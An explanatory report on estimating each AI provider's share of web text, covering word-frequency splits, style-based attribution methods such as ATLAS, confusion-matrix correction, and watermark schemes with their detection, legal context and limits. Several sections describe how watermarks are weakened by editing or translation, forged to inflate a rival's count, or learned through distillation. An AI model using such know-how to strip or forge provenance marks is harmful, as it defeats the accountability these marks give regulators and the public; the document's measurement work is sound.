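Most of this research estimates one total for all models. Kobak and colleagues say that they can't distinguish the influence of different models. But models differ in which words they use most, so the mixture equation could in principle include a separate share for each one.

Geng and colleagues tried this on abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers. They had eleven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, using two prompts. For each word, they divided its actual frequency in recent abstracts by the frequency expected from the pre-ChatGPT trend. They looked for the combination of human and model shares that best explained these ratios across 2,741 common words.

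The split between models is less reliable than the total, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the true shares are 10% for model A and 5% for model B, and both are estimated from only two words. The observed ratio is 0.05 too high for the first word and 0.05 too low for the second.

| | Model A's use of the two words, relative to people | Model B's use | Estimated shares of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
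| Different habits | 5 times and 1 time | 1 time and 5 times | 11% and 4% |
| Similar habits | 5 times and 4 times | 4 times and 5 times | 15% and 0% |

The total is 15% in both rows. But when the models have similar habits, a small error is enough to reduce model B's estimated share to zero and attribute all of its text to model A. Basing the estimate on thousands of words helps, but less if the models use most of those words similarly.

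Real models do resemble each other. When Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of the four companies' models had rewritten an abstract, accuracy was about 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their estimated shares also depended on the choice of words, fluctuating more with 126 very common words, such as "the" and "of", than with the longer list. The clearest pattern was a rise and then a decline in text resembling GPT-3.5's style. Geng and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models had a significant influence and that other companies' models were probably used considerably too, which is far less precise than a quota would require.

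The shares also have to add up to 100%, so text from any model missing from the list gets assigned to the models or human writing it most resembles. The list included small models such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, while many scientists may use larger ones. Similar writing habits across companies' models make this problem worse. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of texts by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 93% to Claude. If a word-based split made the same mistake, it would count Moonshot's text as Anthropic's.

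## Working out which model wrote a text

Another way to divide AI text between providers is to attribute each text separately and add up the results. Each text can be attributed to a provider, a model family (such as Claude Opus) or an exact model. Attribution follows human-or-AI detection, so it starts with text that already looks machine-written. On unedited text from the largest companies, the best methods nearly always identify the right provider. They do much worse on text from other companies, and they rarely identify the exact model.

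### Why models have recognisable styles

A model's choice of words depends on the text it learned from and on later training, in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others. Companies make different choices at both stages, so their models have different writing habits.

Each habit is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up quickly. Suppose each word of a 150-word product review is, on average, 1.05 times as probable under model A as under model B. The whole review is then about 1,500 times as probable under A, because the ratios for all 150 words multiply.

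Desai and colleagues profiled each company's style from the explanations that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave when attributing texts. According to these explanations, GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, write with dry wit and end quietly. Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, and in news articles they invent named sources and quotations. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the three models largely agreed.

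Punctuation can also hint at which model wrote a text. GPT tends to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. These clues are easily lost on the web, where publishing software and copy editors often standardise punctuation.

### Training a classifier

The most direct method is to train a classifier on labelled texts from each model. Sun and colleagues did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They used a text embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, and trained it further to tell the sources apart.

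In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this classifier on five model families. It was 99.6% accurate on new texts from the models it had trained on, but only 72.0% on texts from later models in the same families. A classifier can use any difference between its training texts, including one that disappears in the next release. If one company's model overuses "moreover" and its successor doesn't, the word becomes useless or misleading as a clue.

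### How ATLAS works

Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, trains a separate model to imitate each model family, then checks which imitation predicts the text best. It doesn't train a model to choose between sources.

ATLAS starts with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, and leaves those parameters unchanged. For each family it adds a much smaller set of trainable numbers. Some of them act as a prefix in front of the text, and the rest adjust the matrices inside the model. If W is one of the original matrices, the version for family *k* is:

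W_k = W + B_k A

All the families share the small matrix A, but each family k has its own B_k. Training on GPT's texts changes only GPT's prefix, GPT's B matrices and the shared A matrices, and it raises the probability that the adjusted model gives to each next token. Repeating this for every family produces five versions of Qwen, each good at predicting one family's writing.

To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through all five versions and records the probability that each gives to every token. The obvious next step would be to multiply each version's probabilities together and choose the family with the highest result. ATLAS instead compares the families one token at a time and limits how much any token can count. With only two families, A's score for a token would be:

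score for A = min(1, probability under A / probability under B)

Family A scores 1 on a token if its version predicted that token at least as well as family B's, and less than 1 otherwise. With five families, ATLAS compares each one with the other four. It then averages the scores over the whole text and attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

The limit, called clipping, can change which model is identified as the author. In this invented text of ten tokens, nine ordinary words point to model A and one unusual name points strongly to model B.

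| | Probability under A divided by probability under B | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of nine ordinary words | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One unusual name | 1/10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Whole text | about 1/20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the probabilities favours B by about 20 to 1, entirely because of the name, while clipping favours A. An imitation model is trained on few examples of any rare word, so its most extreme ratios are likely to be its least reliable. If the probabilities were accurate, multiplying them would be the better method, since a real 10,000-to-1 clue should outweigh nine weak ones.

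Clipping helped most when the text came from unfamiliar models. In one set of runs, it raised accuracy on newer versions from 78.2% to 82.8%, and from 67.0% to 72.1% when the subject and prompt changed as well. It made almost no difference on texts from the versions in the training data.

### What happens when models change

To test ATLAS, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called MAABench, which contains 228,520 texts of roughly 90 to 220 words generated by five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They gave every family the same prompts, such as a news headline, so the topic could not reveal the source. They trained ATLAS on news, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews generated by one version of each family.

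| Test | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same versions and kinds of writing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Patent abstracts and forum questions, with a new style of prompt | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Three later versions of each family | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both changes together | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Changing the subject and prompt reduced accuracy only a little, which is encouraging because web pages cover every subject and businesses give models varied instructions. New model versions reduced it much more. ATLAS trained on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its test included Claude Opus 5, released that July. An attribution method could therefore need an update within months.

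Updating ATLAS would take fairly little data. With only 1,000 training texts per family, it still scored 80.1% on later versions, higher than any of the nine rival methods scored with the full training set. The harder problem is that the benchmark includes only unedited texts from five known families, while the web also contains edited texts and texts from other families.

An accuracy of 74.3% would also distort a count of each provider's texts. If each wrong attribution were equally likely to go to any of the other four families, a family that wrote 2% of the texts would appear to have written 7.8%, almost four times its real share. A family that wrote 60% would appear to have written 47%.

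### Naming the company without a list

Desai and colleagues set a more open task. They had 34 models from 11 AI companies each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. The models dated from September 2024 to October 2026. Five language models then read each text and named its source, without a list of candidates, web access or samples of the companies' writing.

| Model making the attribution | Right company, all texts | Right company, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
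| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from the three largest companies, including texts by two models released after it. ATLAS did poorly on later versions, but it was trained on only one version per family, while Opus 5.5 had probably been trained on text from many versions. Fable 5.2 had the best result on the other eight companies, at only 35%.

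Overall accuracy depends on which models wrote the texts. The big three wrote about three-eighths of the texts in this experiment. If they wrote 90% of the AI text in a sample of web pages, and the accuracy rates stayed the same, Fable 5.2 would be right about 93% of the time.

A model that is good at detecting AI text may not be good at identifying which model wrote it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at separating human from AI prose, but in this test it attributed most texts to OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of their actual source.

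Exact models were much harder to identify than companies. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. A limit on each system would require identifying the exact model, since a provider can offer several at once. A classifier trained on text from every current model might do better, but the ATLAS results cover only model families.

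### Models that resemble a rival's

Attribution can go wrong in a consistent direction. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to Claude, and did the same with texts by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT.

Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain this. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output, and the student can pick up the teacher's style along with its abilities. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and several other companies of distilling Claude, though it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Elon Musk admitted in court testimony that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

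Ko and colleagues tested whether a teacher's style survives distillation. They used ATLAS to classify texts from six student models, whose teachers are publicly known, as GPT, Claude or Gemini. For every student, the most common label was the true teacher, with between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts. Two students of GPT were classified as GPT even though their developers had built them on different base models. So distillation can transfer a style, but a resemblance doesn't prove distillation, because a developer that trains on web pages full of Claude's text might produce a similar resemblance unintentionally.

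An attributing model may also guess a famous name when it doesn't recognise the style. Desai and colleagues think this happened with most of the open-weight models' texts that were attributed to Claude, because the explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three attributing models noted the same dry wit in these two models' texts as in Claude's, and noted it far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3. A real change of style is therefore a more likely explanation for K3's results than ignorance of Moonshot's models.

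Attribution also depends on which models are listed as candidates. ATLAS attributed 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude when its only choices were GPT, Claude and Gemini, though Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most texts by that model to Moonshot. The model a text is mistaken for can also change between releases. ATLAS found that MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's writing was most like Claude's, while the models in the other experiment mostly attributed texts by its successor, M3, to GPT. The difference in methods may explain part of the change, but an error rate measured on one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

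### From attributions to provider shares

Researchers can correct consistent errors if they know the error rates. They first run the attribution method on texts of known origin and record how often it gives each answer in a confusion table. This invented example shows the rates for three providers, where C's model writes much like A's.

| Provider that wrote the text | Attributed to A | Attributed to B | Attributed to C |
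| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose A really wrote 20% of the AI text on the web, B 60% and C 20%. The share attributed to A would be:

0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 60% + 0.80 × 20% = 36.8%

B would get 61.2% and C only 2%. A's apparent share is nearly twice its real one, mostly because of text that C's model wrote.

The correction works backwards from the attributed shares. Only C's texts are attributed to C, and only one in ten of them is, so C's attributed share of 2% means a true share of 20%. C's other texts must then account for 16 points of A's attributed share and 2 points of B's. Subtracting these leaves 20.8% for A and 59.2% for B. Correcting for the few texts from A's models that are attributed to B, and the reverse, gives the true shares of 20% and 60%.

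With more providers, the same calculation uses matrices:

attributed shares = M × true shares

true shares = M⁻¹ × attributed shares

Each entry in M is the probability that a text from one provider gets a particular attribution, and the inverse, M⁻¹, corrects for misattribution. With two categories, human and AI, this becomes the correction for detector error used on counts of AI pages.

The example gives the right answer because the rates are exact. In practice, dividing C's 2% by 0.1 also multiplies any error in that figure by ten. If the method attributed just 1% of A's and B's texts to C, and the table still listed that rate as zero, the estimate for C would rise from 20% to 28%.

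A new release can cause a larger error. Suppose C updates its model, and the method now attributes 85% of C's texts to A, 10% to B and 5% to C. An analyst who still uses the old table would get these results:

| Provider | True share | Attributed share | Corrected with the old table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 37.8% | 29.2% |
| B | 60% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| C | 20% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Even after correction, the estimate for A is almost 50% too high, even though A's behavior hasn't changed. If the method classified C's texts exactly as it classifies A's, M would have no inverse, and the analyst could estimate only A and C's combined share. Kimi K3 and Claude are close enough to this case to be a concern.

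### Texts with more than one source

All these calculations assume that each text has a single source. But a shop owner might draft a page with ChatGPT, have Claude improve it and use Gemini to translate it. A marketing tool might do the same without telling its customers which models it uses. The question of which model wrote the page then has no single correct answer.

Suppose GPT drafts 100 pages and Claude later completely rewrites 40 of them. If a regulator attributes each page to the model that drafted it, OpenAI is responsible for all 100. If the regulator goes by the final wording, OpenAI is responsible for 60 and Anthropic for 40. If any involvement counts, OpenAI is responsible for 100 and Anthropic for 40, so 40 pages are counted twice. The regulator could also split responsibility for each rewritten page between the two companies, but would need a rule for how much a rewrite counts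 relative to a draft.

Attribution also depends on whether the measure counts wording or ideas. If Gemini writes an article in Portuguese and GPT translates it into English, counting wording would attribute the English page to OpenAI, and counting ideas would attribute it to Google.

Human editing leaves less evidence of which model wrote a text. In the earlier example of a 150-word review, the evidence favoured model A by about 1,500 to 1. If the owner replaces half the words with ones that favour neither model, the ratio falls to about 39 to 1. Attributing each sentence separately also leaves less evidence for each decision, since a 30-word sentence would favour A by only about 4 to 1. Ko and colleagues leave texts by several authors to future work.

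### How providers split the real web

No published study appears to have divided a representative sample of web pages by AI provider. The large prevalence studies used tools that could not identify the provider, such as the Pew Research Center study's single human-to-AI score. Geng and colleagues used word frequencies to make a similar split of scientific abstracts, but their results are very approximate and cover only a narrow kind of writing.

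The figures closest to a measured breakdown of AI text by company come from the detector company Pangram, as repeated by *AI News Digest* (2026). OpenAI's share was more than half, Anthropic's had risen from 4.3% to 14.9%, and that of Google's Gemini had fallen from 12% to 1.9%. The digest doesn't specify which texts Pangram counted, over what period or with what error rates. If the texts came from Pangram's customers, they might include many student essays and few product pages. The figures are leads for further research and can't be used as shares of the web.

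Chatbot traffic suggests a very different split. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports figures from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that Gemini rose from 7.3% to 26.7% of visits and Claude reached nearly 8%. The digest describes Similarweb's data as supporting Gemini's decline, but Gemini's share of visits more than tripled over the year The Decoder covers. The digest may refer to a different period. Like token counts, visits include much use that never leads to a published page. The traffic figures also leave out mobile apps and business customers who connect to a model directly, and those customers may produce a large share of commercial web pages.

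Differences in detection could also affect a provider's share, because texts that the detector misses are never attributed to a model. In Graphite's test, Pangram missed 3.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's articles and 0.35% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This difference would lower a Gemini share of 12% only to about 11.7%, so it can't explain a figure of 1.9%. The effect would be larger with a weaker detector or heavily edited text.

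A proper study would start with a random sample of pages that a detector had flagged. A sample of 10,000 pages would give a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points for a provider with a 15% share. Opus 5.5 cost Desai and colleagues about $55 per 1,000 documents in their human-or-AI test, so at a similar price it could attribute the whole sample for only about $550.

Building the confusion table would take far more work. Researchers would need reference texts from every widely used model, including older and cheaper ones, in the same forms as the sample (product pages, service descriptions and articles). They would also need edited and translated versions of these texts, and a rule for pages with several sources. Texts generated in a laboratory might still differ from what customers publish, so the researchers should test the table on web pages whose publishers have recorded which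 model they used.

The study would also need an "unknown" category, which is hard to provide. When Ko and colleagues allowed ATLAS to leave texts unassigned, it left 68.2% of texts by Falcon3-7B and 74.6% of texts by Granite-3.0-8B unassigned. Both are small models with no reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini. But for each of seven recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, it left at most 0.4% unassigned. The category would therefore catch most text from models with unfamiliar styles, but most text from a close imitator would still count towards the company whose models it resembles.

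## Watermarks as a count of each provider's output

A rival can copy a model's style without having its watermark key. A watermark therefore avoids the main weakness of attribution by style, as long as the provider marks its text and the mark survives until someone tests for it. If every provider used its own key, an auditor could test a sample of the web against each key and count the matches.

### The green-list watermark

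Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple scheme. Before a model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher scores mean a higher chance of being chosen. The watermark adjusts those scores:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, called γ.
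3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model chooses its next token using the adjusted scores.

If δ is 2, every green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If γ is 0.25 and all tokens started out equally likely, the model chooses a green token 71% of the time instead of 25%. The boost has little effect when the next word is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" but is red, the model still chooses it at least 93% of the time.

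The lists change at every step, so readers don't see the same favourite words again and again. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens. The test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number. The numerator is the amount by which G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G under chance. Suppose a page has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Chance would give about 50, so z = 30 / √37.5, or about 4.9.

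Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, a cutoff they calculate about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. They tested this cutoff on 200-token texts from a small model, with γ at 0.5, and detected 98.4% of the marked ones. The misses were mainly predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised. Today's larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

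### SynthID-Text and its live test

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses for its Gemini models. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The model first draws candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. The software pairs them up and uses the key and the four preceding tokens to give each candidate a random score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random, and the winners get new scores in the next round. Three rounds require eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require a billion candidates, but software can calculate the result without drawing them all.

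To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores of the chosen tokens and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In the first round, when the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When both candidates are the same token, the winner scores 1 only half the time, as in unmarked text. Predictable passages therefore carry little of the watermark, because their candidates are often the same token.

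With two candidates per match, each word's chance of winning the tournament, averaged over all possible random scores, equals its original probability, so in theory the watermark shouldn't make the model's word choices worse. Google tested this in normal use by adding the watermark to some Gemini responses and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) notes that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

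The live test is good evidence that a large provider can mark its text without annoying its users. But it didn't measure how often the mark survives on published web pages, and a count would depend on that. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that their usual settings somewhat reduce the variety between responses, so a watermark could add slightly to the sameness that is one of the suspected harms of AI text.

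### From a mark to a count

To count each provider's output, the auditor would draw a random sample of new pages, test each one against every key, and then calculate:

provider's pages = (hits − expected false hits) / (marked share × sensitivity) × (all pages / sampled pages)

The marked share is the proportion of the provider's pages that had a watermark when the model wrote them. Sensitivity here refers only to those marked pages.

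In an invented example, a country's websites publish 1,000,000 pages in a month, and an auditor samples 100,000 of them. Provider A's key matches 3,003 pages. At a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, about three of those are false matches. If A marks all its text and the test detects 60% of marked pages, A produced about 5,000 of the sampled pages and about 50,000 of the month's total.

Random sampling adds an error of only about 1,800 pages in either direction. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters far more, because an actual sensitivity of 40% would put A's total at 75,000 pages. A census would therefore need a good estimate of how much marked text remains detectable after ordinary publication more than a larger sample.

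If a provider uses a single key for all its models, the watermark gives only a total for that provider. Counting each system separately would require a different key for each model. Anthropic says its key can show whether Claude was likely to have been involved, but doesn't mention identifying a particular Claude model.

### False hits from many keys

Each extra key gives every page another chance to match by accident. The table shows what would happen if an auditor tested a million unmarked pages, assuming the tests are independent. The 1% rate is the target at which OpenAI reported results for its watermark, textGrain, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*.

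| False positive rate per test | Keys | False hits | Pages with at least one false hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 100,000 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 20 | 600 | about 600 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100 | 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 200,000 | about 182,000 |

For a large provider, 30 false hits hardly matter. But if a provider wrote only 20 of the million pages, most of its apparent hits would be false, which is the base-rate problem again. At a 1% false-positive rate, this would be true even of a provider that wrote a few thousand pages.

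An accusation about a single page needs a stricter cutoff. Checking a million pages against 20 keys takes 20 million tests. To expect no more than one false positive, the auditor would have to raise the z cutoff from 4 to about 5.3, and would then classify the page with 80 green tokens as unmarked.

The figure of 3 in 100,000 is an approximation based on the normal curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives each token an independent chance of being green, which allows an exact test. On a 200-token page with γ at 0.25, z exceeds 4 when at least 75 tokens are green. The exact probability of this happening by chance is about 6 in 100,000, so an auditor using the approximation would expect about half as many false hits as actually occur.

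Repetition can cause more false hits. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", each repetition of the name adds a green token to an article's count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. The same problem can occur across pages, because a standard legal notice that happens to contain many green tokens could produce a false match on every site that uses it. As with detectors, an auditor could measure these errors on archived pages from before 2022.

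### Short, edited and translated pages

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 40% of a page's tokens are green and γ is 0.25, z is 4.9 at 200 tokens but only about 2.4 at 50. At that share, a page would need about 134 tokens to reach a z of 4. Many product reviews and short notices would be shorter than that, so the count would be too low for a provider whose customers write mainly short texts.

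Subject matter causes a similar bias. Anthropic says its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, is sparser in factual passages and code because the model has fewer choices there. A company whose model writes technical manuals would get fewer watermark detections per page than one whose model writes lifestyle blogs.

Editing a small share of a text's words removes a larger share of the watermark evidence. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so the score works as intended only if all five are unchanged. If someone changes 10% of a text's tokens at random, 59% of the tokens still meet that condition, and if they change 25%, 24% do.

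OpenAI's tests of textGrain show a similarly steep fall in detection. Antena 3 reports that the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones on subjects such as psychology, but far fewer in mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

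Suppose two providers each write 10,000 pages of that length. The first provider's customers publish the text unchanged, and the second's replace a quarter of the words. The auditor would find about 9,200 pages from the first provider and 1,700 from the second. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how sensitive the detector is to each provider's text after customers edit it, and nobody has published such figures.

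Counting watermarks treats translation much as attribution by wording does. Claude chooses every word of its translations, so Anthropic says that they carry Claude's mark, whoever wrote the original. A page translated by a tool without a watermark would not count towards any provider. Proofreading changes so few words that the mark may be undetectable.

### Quotations and forged marks

A provider's count can also include pages its model didn't write. If a journalist quotes three paragraphs of Claude's output to criticise them, the article may contain enough watermarked text to match Anthropic's key.

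In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) argue that the usual guarantee against false positives doesn't cover such cases. It applies only to text written independently of the key, but people now read, quote and copy AI text all the time. They propose judging a watermark against an ideal record of everything the model has written. Flagged text is a false positive if a stated rule, such as exact matching, wouldn't trace it to that record. By this standard, only the quoted paragraphs in the journalist's article count as the provider's output. Anyone counting pages has to decide how to classify an article that mixes the two.

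Deliberate forgery is a more serious problem for a quota. Someone who learns enough about a watermark may be able to produce text that carries it without using the provider's model. A competitor or hostile customer could do this to use up the provider's allowance.

The correction for missed pages exaggerates the effect of forgery. In the example with 50,000 pages from provider A, suppose somebody publishes another 10,000 pages with A's mark. About 1,000 of them end up in the sample, and all of them match because the forger has left the mark intact. But the auditor assumes that the test finds only 60% of A's pages, so they correct the 1,000 extra hits to 1,667 pages in the sample. The 10,000 forged pages therefore add about 16,700 to A's estimated total.

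A watermark might also spread without any intent to forge it. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, cites work by Gu and colleagues showing that a model can learn a watermark through distillation. If a rival's model learned part of a provider's watermark this way, some of the rival's text might be counted as that provider's. It is unknown how often this would happen with today's commercial watermarks. A provider that kept logs of its outputs could dispute suspicious hits by comparing them with the logs.

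### Who should hold the keys

Publishing the keys would let anyone repeat the count, but it would also show which word choices produce a match, and people could use that to avoid or imitate the mark. A public detector that keeps the key hidden still carries some of this risk, since people can learn from its answers. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys, so most people can't test a text for Claude's mark.

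It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model watermarks its text at all. Desyatirikov tried in September 2026 using only prompts and responses. He asked a model to copy a number and then choose one of four words, because a watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. The published version of the test detected a watermark on a small model he controlled but found none in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

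One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token choice when the same preceding tokens have already appeared earlier in the text. If the software also counts the prompt as earlier text, copying a number from the prompt turns off the watermark in the place being tested. Desyatirikov built such a version, and the test didn't detect its watermark. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

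A redesigned test found a large effect on Fable and little on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed an effect about as large. After Anthropic began marking the two other Claude models, one of them began to show a similar effect, with no refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. An auditor still couldn't base a count on this kind of evidence and would need the key or access to a detector.

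If each provider runs its own detector, it has an incentive to underreport hits. An auditor could check for this by secretly including, among the pages being tested, some written with the provider's model under an ordinary account. An independent body could instead hold all the keys and run every test itself, but one leak would then damage every provider's watermark. *DHMark* (2026) mentions a third option, a system called PVMark, in which the provider keeps the key but supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the detector correctly. This proof is called a zero-knowledge proof because it doesn't reveal the key.

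Wider access to watermark detectors may be possible. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes marking text with two keys. Anyone could query a detector that uses the first key, and the provider would keep the second private. In the paper's experiments, a private test using both keys caught most forgeries designed to pass the public detector, so an official count would use that test. Public access made watermarks only slightly easier to remove. The experiments used open-weight models and the researchers' own watermarks, so large commercial deployments remain untested.

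### Which providers mark their text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). It has also released code for SynthID-Text so that other developers can use it (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic first watermarked text from models launched on or after 2 August 2026, then added older models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. The marks apply worldwide and, for most of these models, also when customers use them through other companies' cloud services. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Anthropic lets eligible regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations apply to use its detector.

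In 2024 OpenAI had a working text watermark but hadn't released it. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company as saying that the watermark was very accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but was less robust when somebody translated or reworded the whole text. OpenAI also worried that watermarking could disproportionately affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Providers also have a commercial reason not to watermark, because customers who dislike watermarks can switch to a provider that doesn't use them.

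OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026, when it announced plans in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* to mark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex over the following weeks, but only for users in the EU. The company still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that software developers anywhere can turn on the mark for certain models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

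These differences in coverage would distort a count. Suppose one provider writes 100,000 pages and marks 15% of them, while another writes 30,000 and marks them all. A detector that catches 60% of marked pages would find 9,000 from the first provider and 18,000 from the second, though the first wrote more than three times as much. To correct the count, the auditor would need to know what share of each provider's published pages is marked, which the provider may not know either.

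It is much less clear whether Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the main Chinese developers watermark text. InfoQ's description of Meta's marking covers images, audio and video. Providers also can't mark pages their models wrote before they introduced a watermark. A census starting in December 2026 could therefore count some of the new pages but very few of the existing ones.

### What the law requires

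Most of this recent activity is a response to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI output, including text, to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under a later change to the law, providers had until 2 December to bring systems already on the market into line, a deadline also noted in Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

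The Act makes an exception for AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied, so some AI-assisted pages can lawfully have no mark. Article 50(4) separately requires some publishers to disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This rule would rarely cover pages on everyday topics such as garden hoses.

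Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, and Anthropic reports that it has about 190 signatories. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes the code's measure on transparency of provenance information as optional, so neither Article 50(2) nor the code requires a text watermark to name its provider.

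China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require many services to show a visible label on AI text and to record the provider's name or code in the metadata of generated files. But the visible label doesn't have to name the provider, and the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a web page. The rules encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. CREATe suggests that Claude's text watermark might also help Anthropic comply with it, but the marking duties in the Act as passed in 2024 apply to images, video and audio, not text. A large provider's marks must include its name and the system's name and version, which is the information a limit on each system would require.

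| Law | Covers text? | Must the mark identify the provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | No |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | In file metadata, but not in the visible label |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, with the system's name and version |

European regulators may also want something other than a count by provider. A European Commission study of text marking (2026) lists interoperability among its criteria, meaning a unified way to detect AI text regardless of provider or technology. A tool that returns only "AI" or "no mark found" would meet that aim, but an auditor would also need to see which provider's key matched.

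## Counting from providers' own records

A watermark count starts with published pages and works back to the provider. The opposite route starts with the provider's records of what its models generated, and estimates how much of that reached the public web and stayed there:

text online = tokens generated × share that is prose meant for others × share published × share still online

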